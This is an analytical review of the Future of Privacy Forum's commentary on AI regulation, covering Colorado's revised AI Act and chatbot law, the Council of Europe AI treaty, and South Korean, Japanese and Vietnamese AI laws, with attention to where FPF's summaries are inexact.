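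The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* (2026) describes the change as a shift from preventing discrimination to providing transparency.

| | Colorado AI Act (2024) | SB 189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision, or could alter one | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences such a decision |
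| Developers | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; tell deployers about limitations and possible biases; publish information about high-risk systems; report discrimination to the attorney general | Tell deployers about intended uses, training data, known limitations and risks, and how to monitor the system; announce significant updates |
| Deployers | Take reasonable care; run a risk management programme; carry out an impact assessment every year; report discrimination | Tell people before using the system; explain its role after an adverse decision |
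| People affected | Explanation, correction and appeal after an adverse decision | The same three rights, in a narrower form |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; a defence for those who fix a violation and follow a recognised risk framework | Attorney general; 60 days to fix a violation before penalties |

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), for example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants must tell them about it, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the ranking influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can ask who made the software and what kinds of personal data it used, and she can correct false facts about herself, but not the score.

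She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, considers the underlying evidence and does not simply defer to the software. These criteria resemble those European authorities apply under the GDPR, but a Colorado employer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

FPF's account of SB 189 is clear but not always exact. FPF wrote that the attorney general "may" make rules on the notices and rights that follow an adverse decision, but the Act requires him to adopt them by 1 January 2027. FPF also described the exemption for legal compliance as covering only terrorism and money laundering, when the Act exempts work on sanctions and fraud prevention too.

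It matters more whether the law covers people who already have a job. FPF wrote in May that the law applied only to hiring decisions. The Act does refer to employment that "creates or may create" an employment relationship, but it also counts employees as consumers and includes decisions that terminate an opportunity or reduce pay. By July FPF was telling the attorney general that it was unclear whether the law covered software for choosing whom to dismiss, which is the better reading.

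FPF explains the choice between the two laws largely by what companies prefer. Those with large compliance departments may like detailed rules on what counts as reasonable, while start-ups may prefer to spend less now and risk a lawsuit later. Under the 2024 Act, companies that complied with its requirements were also presumed to have taken reasonable care. Under SB 189 they have fewer duties but less certainty about how a court would judge a discrimination claim.

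This analysis is useful to a company's lawyer, but it barely addresses whether the new law will catch as much discrimination as the old one. FPF notes that the remaining notices may help people bring claims under existing law. But an applicant who learns that software ranked her low still won't know how it ranks other people of her race or sex. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) gives more weight to the losses and describes the deleted duties as important safety and testing requirements.

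### What FPF asked Colorado to do

SB 189 left much of the detail to the attorney general, who invited comments before drafting rules. On 13 July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) asked him to bring the new law closer to the Colorado Privacy Act, which already regulates profiling that leads to important decisions. Many companies will have to comply with both.

FPF's request about developers would help the people whom the software evaluates. FPF suggested reading the "known risks" that developers must disclose to include whatever deployers need to know under privacy and anti-discrimination law. For a university that buys software to score applicants, this would include the results of tests for unequal effects by race, sex or age. FPF overlooked a clause that already requires developers to supply the information deployers need for their notices. But that clause does not extend to privacy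 and anti-discrimination law, so the request would still add to what developers must disclose, and it would restore part of what the legislature took out.

FPF's suggestion on scope, by contrast, could narrow what SB 189 covers. FPF called "materially influence" an untested standard and proposed using the Colorado Privacy Act's wording or a threshold such as California's, where the technology must "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. California's rule doesn't cover software if a person understands its output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to decide, so many hiring tools that only rank candidates would be excluded. But SB 189 lists ranking, scoring and recommending as ways to influence a decision, so a rule that adopted California's test would seem to contradict the statute. FPF also called California's threshold "tested", though its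 own report had listed the regulations as a draft nine months earlier.

FPF made a similar proposal on individual rights. The Colorado Privacy Act lets people opt out of some automated profiling in advance, and SB 189 lets them seek human review after an adverse decision. FPF argued that requiring both for the same activity would be "duplicative rather than protective", and pointed to California, where a company may offer either. But FPF also acknowledged that the opt-out is preventive and the review is a remedy, and an applicant may see no reason to opt out until the software has rejected her. The legislature granted both rights, so choosing between them is a policy decision rather than a clarification.

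The consumer groups EPIC (2026) and the Consumer Federation of America, along with the children's advocacy group Fairplay, saw different faults in the same law and asked the attorney general to close loopholes in it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) followed in August and set a hearing for 26 October. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), SB 189 will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

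### Impact assessments without a mandate

SB 189 removed the duty to carry out annual impact assessments, but some companies do them anyway. FPF described their methods in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, a December 2024 report based on discussions with people in the private sector. Companies commonly start by deciding that a system needs an assessment. They then gather information about the model and the system built on it, weigh the risks against the benefits, and choose and test ways to manage the risks.

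The companies had trouble getting enough information from developers and vendors, foreseeing the relevant risks, and judging whether their measures had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The report relies on companies' own descriptions of their practices, and companies willing to talk to FPF probably do more than most to manage risk.

These difficulties support both sides of the Colorado debate. If companies cannot tell whether a risk is acceptable, requiring an assessment may produce paperwork without making anyone safer. But deployers who assess risks voluntarily have little power to make vendors cooperate, and SB 189 dropped the requirement that developers disclose possible biases. Granting FPF's request on "known risks" would directly address that problem.

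The retreat from mandatory assessments is also only partial, because some privacy laws still require them. Connecticut's SB 1295, in effect since July 2026, requires them for profiling that leads to significant decisions, and California's privacy regulations require risk assessments. Gluck and colleagues acknowledge this, but a reader who remembers only their headline about narrower AI laws could miss these requirements.

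### The chatbot tracker

In 2026 state legislators turned their attention to chatbots, after several families alleged that companion chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Its table shows only bills that have passed at least one chamber, including any in Congress. For each bill, the table lists the sponsor and status and marks the provisions under six headings.

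Colorado's HB 1263, enacted in 2026, has provisions that fit all six. The summary below draws on FPF's comments and its *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026).

| Tracker heading | What HB 1263 provides |
|---|---|
| Disclosure and transparency | Operators tell users that the service is AI, and report to the state every year |
| Age assurance and access controls | Operators estimate users' ages and give minors or parents control over account settings |
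| Content safety | No sexual content for minors; measures against simulated emotional dependence; no suggestion that output equals a licensed professional's advice |
| Harm prevention | A protocol for conversations about suicide or self-harm; no rewards that encourage minors to keep using the service |
| Data protection | Privacy settings that minors or parents can adjust |
| Liability and enforcement | The attorney general's office writes the detailed rules |

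Most of these duties begin on 1 January 2027, and annual reporting begins that July. The tracker's marks show which states regulate the same subject, but not how strict each law is. The hardest questions are often about wording. For example, HB 1263 exempts services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic". A chatbot that tracks orders clearly qualifies for the exemption, but FPF asked the attorney general for guidance on tutoring tools and workplace assistants that remember users and can move into broader conversation. It also noted that laws in several states refer to "emotional dependence" without defining it.

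FPF advised against a fixed list of approved ways to estimate age. Federal rules on children's privacy have such a list for checking parental consent, and most companies stick to it for fear of liability, even when newer methods would collect less data. FPF also asked Colorado to let chatbot companies rely on the age signals that another new state law requires operating systems to send. This would save companies work and could spare users from giving them more personal data.

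FPF warned that software often misses indirect statements about suicide and self-harm, and that looking for them means analysing very sensitive conversations. It recommended judging companies by whether they have reasonable, documented procedures, and limiting how they use the data.

### Federal pre-emption

A federal law or court ruling that overrode state AI laws would make much of this work obsolete. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds.

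The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions)* (2025) takes no side on whether the federal government should override state AI laws, but it raises two difficulties. Many state rules on AI are part of privacy, civil rights or consumer law, so it is unclear which ones count as "AI laws". And when Congress overrides state rules, it usually replaces them with a federal standard, whereas a moratorium could leave nothing in their place.

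FPF is less reserved about privacy. In 2026 it called comprehensive federal privacy legislation "overdue" and described it as a foundation for AI governance. That position and its complaints about a patchwork of state rules suggest sympathy for a national standard, but they don't amount to support for blocking state laws before one exists.

### Who uses the state analysis

The clearest sign of official interest in FPF's work is in Colorado, where the legislature's website hosts FPF's policy brief on the 2024 Act. The Colorado Attorney General's Office also posts all the comments it receives online, including FPF's from July, and may add them to the official rulemaking record, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). However, anyone could comment, so the posting does not show that officials found FPF's comments persuasive. The adopted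 rules will be better evidence of that, particularly if they follow FPF on developers' disclosures or on the choice between opting out and appealing.

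## What does FPF say about the Council of Europe's AI treaty and South Korea's AI law?

FPF uses the EU AI Act as its reference point for AI law elsewhere. It has compared the Act with the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which binds governments and leaves them to write the detailed rules, and with South Korea's AI law, which binds companies directly but sets low fines.

### The Framework Convention on AI

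The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries. It negotiated its Framework Convention on AI over two years, with the United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members taking part. FPF's *The World's First Binding Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a treaty of broad principles may attract more countries than a detailed one.

FPF describes the treaty as open to countries outside the Council of Europe, which is only partly true. Under Article 30 of the Council of Europe's official text (2024), the Council's members, the EU and the non-members that helped draft the treaty may sign it. Any other country can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if it is invited with the agreement of every existing party. South Korea, which FPF does not list among the negotiators, would need such an invitation.

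Countries that join the treaty must keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty sets out seven principles: human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Countries must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI. Where their international obligations require remedies for human rights violations, people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and to complain to an authority. FPF's two-page fact sheet, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Marcu, 2024), leaves out these remedies, although they matter most to people harmed by an AI system.

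FPF finds that the treaty's provisions on monitoring, documenting and testing for risk are similar to those in the EU AI Act. But the treaty does not sort systems into levels of risk or ban any uses. Each country only has to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty therefore lets a government allow emotion recognition at work, which the EU bans, if that government considers it compatible with those principles.

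FPF also compares the final treaty with a draft from December 2023 to show how negotiators loosened the text. The draft repeatedly defined the "lifecycle" of an AI system as design, development, use and decommissioning, but the final version names these stages only in the preamble. Negotiators dropped a principle on protecting health and, optionally, the environment, as well as optional requirements on accuracy, data quality and cybersecurity. The final version's article on reliability mentions only measures that "could include" requirements for adequate quality and security.

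Elsewhere FPF makes the treaty's duties sound firmer than they are. It lists testing systems before their first use as a requirement, but the treaty requires this only "where appropriate". It also says countries must create controlled environments for testing AI, but Article 13 only calls on them to enable their creation.

### Private companies and national security

FPF's account of the treaty's scope omits an important duty. According to a heading in its post, the treaty "Only Applies to Public Authorities and Private Actors acting on their behalf", and Marcu gives the same rule. That accurately summarises Article 3(1)(a) of the Council of Europe's text, but Article 3(1)(b) also obliges each country to address the risks from all other private AI. A country can do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare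 which it has chosen.

FPF is right that the treaty does not itself impose duties on ordinary companies. However, it wrote that they would be covered only if countries "decide to extend its scope in national law", which makes covering them sound optional. Countries must address private AI, though they can choose how. The abstract of *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Lund University legal scholar Stoyanova, likewise describes the treaty as covering the use of AI by both public authorities and private actors.

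The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists declarations by three parties or signatories so far (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine will take other, unspecified measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, so the treaty should add little to what companies there already have to do. By delaying the AI Act's rules for hiring tools and other high-risk AI, the Digital Omnibus has also delayed the EU's main means of carrying out the treaty for those systems.

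Governments need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not define national security, so the term can be read broadly. It excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. FPF's post explains all this correctly, but the fact sheet omits the exception for testing.

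### Monitoring and ratification

The treaty's parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties to discuss problems, recommend interpretations and consider amendments. FPF presents this body mainly as a forum for cooperation. It cites as a model the committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. That committee meets three times a year.

The treaty also requires each party to report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, including on what it has done about private companies. Each party must give one or more independent domestic bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance. FPF's post and fact sheet mention neither duty, although these are the closest the treaty comes to enforcement. The treaty sets no penalties, and countries must settle disputes about it by negotiation or other peaceful means.

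The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after that requirement is met. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU had ratified the treaty a month earlier, but in late October the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed no other ratification, so the treaty cannot take effect before February 2027.

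In 2024 FPF advised readers to watch how widely countries outside the Council of Europe adopted the treaty. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed it, but none has ratified it. ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, concludes that the treaty's value depends on ratification beyond Europe.

### South Korea's AI Framework Act

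By FPF's count, South Korea's parliament combined 20 competing bills into the AI Framework Act of December 2024. The Act regulates AI and also supports data centres, training data and small companies. FPF's analysis, *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, uses a machine translation that FPF warns may contain inaccuracies.

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if it may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and is used in a listed area. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) lists these areas, which include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, school assessment, public decision-making, and judgments that significantly affect someone's rights, such as hiring and loan screening. The government can add others by decree. FPF's post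 has a shorter list that omits hiring and lending, so a recruiter or bank that read only the post could miss that the Act covers its work.

Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that a service uses it and indicate that the output is AI-generated. If the output includes sounds, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, the notice must be clear to users, but artistic works may carry it in a way that does not spoil them. These duties contradict FPF's claim in its summary that providers of non-high-impact systems "are not regulated".

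Developers of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act left it to a decree to set the amount of training compute above which these duties apply. Foreign companies above a certain size that have no address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic representative, who submits safety results and deals with the ministry over whether a system is high-impact.

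South Korea's maximum fine is KRW 30 million, or about $21,000. The EU's highest fixed fine is more than 1,700 times as large at the exchange rates FPF used. FPF also notes that Korea bans no AI practices and only encourages impact assessments. As an incentive, public agencies must give priority to high-impact products that have undergone an assessment. FPF considers this use of public procurement fairly new.

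FPF calls the Act a balance between innovation and regulation, but critics disagree about which side it favours. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank focused on innovation, argues that the Act's "blunt regulatory mandates" could undermine its support for industry. APC, an international network of civil society groups, reports that Korean campaigners wanted a law but objected that this one was rushed, with only two subcommittee meetings to review it. APC links the law to a global "race to the bottom". FPF's comparison partly supports the campaigners, because Korea has no counterpart to the EU's bans and its fines are small for a large company. ITIF's case therefore has to rest mainly on the cost of complying.

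### A foreign hiring tool in Korea

South Korea's AI law applies to activities abroad that affect Korea's market or users, so it covers a company with no office in Korea that sells software there for ranking job applicants. FPF thinks the law may reach further than the EU AI Act, since even an "indirect" effect on the market could be enough. But "indirectly" is FPF's own interpretation of Article 4, and the EU AI Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

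Before release, the company must review whether its tool is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. Because the Act names employment screening, the answer is probably yes. The company must then:

- tell users in advance that the product uses AI
- run a risk management plan
- plan how to explain results, including the main criteria and an overview of the training data, as far as is technically possible
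- protect users and ensure human oversight
- keep documents that show what it has done

The company should also try to carry out an impact assessment, which would help it sell to public agencies. If the tool writes summaries of candidates, the company must indicate that AI generated them.

FPF does not explain whether "users" means only the employer or also the applicants. It also equates the Act's two kinds of AI business with developers and deployers, which is misleading here because FPF describes the second kind as offering products or services that use someone else's AI. An employer that only ranks its own applicants does not appear to fit that description, although it would be a deployer with duties under the EU AI Act.

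Korea's privacy law gives applicants some protection by letting people object to significant automated decisions and ask for explanations (Ko, Kim and colleagues 2025, *South Korea Trends and Developments*). FPF's table omits this because it compares only the two AI laws. FPF warns that the privacy regulator and the ministry may both supervise the same system, and reports that the regulator planned to review AI-based human resources services in 2025.

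The ministry can fine the company for failing to give notice. If the company has no risk plan, FPF says the ministry would first order a correction and could fine the company only if it disobeyed.

### The decree and enforcement

FPF wrote before the implementing decree, which had to settle the threshold for large models, the size at which foreign companies need a representative, and the criteria for high-impact AI. The ministry presented a draft in September 2025. In the opinion piece *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, privacy lawyer Min contrasted the draft with the EU-style framework that many abroad had expected.

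The decree applies the duties on large models only to those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in California and New York. A foreign company needs a representative if, for instance, it has annual revenue of KRW 1 trillion or a million daily users in Korea, so a small seller of hiring software might not need one.

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Three weeks earlier, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, parliament had amended it to define training data and to rename and strengthen the national AI committee. FPF's description of the committee is therefore out of date. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. It is unclear whether the ministry has ordered any company to correct a violation.

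### Japan and Vietnam

Japan chose a lighter approach in its AI Promotion Act of May 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* compares the three laws.

| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim, as FPF reads it | Protect rights, health and safety | Balance innovation and risk | Economic growth |
| Banned practices | Yes | None | None |
| Special category for risky uses | High-risk AI | High-impact AI | None |
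| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | KRW 30 million | None |

Japanese companies need only "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. FPF calls this their only direct obligation but later writes that the Act imposes none. The inconsistency hardly matters because the duty is not binding. The government can analyse violations of people's rights and advise companies, and Japanese media reported that it could probably name serious offenders publicly. FPF thinks the damage to a company's reputation could be a strong deterrent, but it gives no example.

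FPF inferred from Japan and South Korea that the region was starting a trend towards "innovation-first" laws, in contrast to the EU's. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, complicates this because it draws on the EU AI Act, according to Le (2026) in *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*. A Vietnamese official told Le that the law was safer than South Korea's and promoted development like Japan's. Most existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026).

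FPF's brief *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025) covers the country's laws on personal data and on data generally. It is useful to a company whose AI handles personal data there, but it does not replace an analysis of the AI law.

There is little evidence of who uses this international work. IAPP's *Japan passes innovation-focused AI governance bill* quotes Josh Lee, who runs FPF's Asia-Pacific office. He was more cautious than FPF's post, and said other countries would follow depending on whether the Japanese and Korean laws seemed to produce growth. *FPF at PDP Week 2025*, by Ang and Akash, describes his office's part in a week of events that Singapore's privacy regulator hosted in July 2025. Taking part gives FPF access to officials, but it does not show that any government has relied on FPF's analysis of the treaty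 or the Korean Act.
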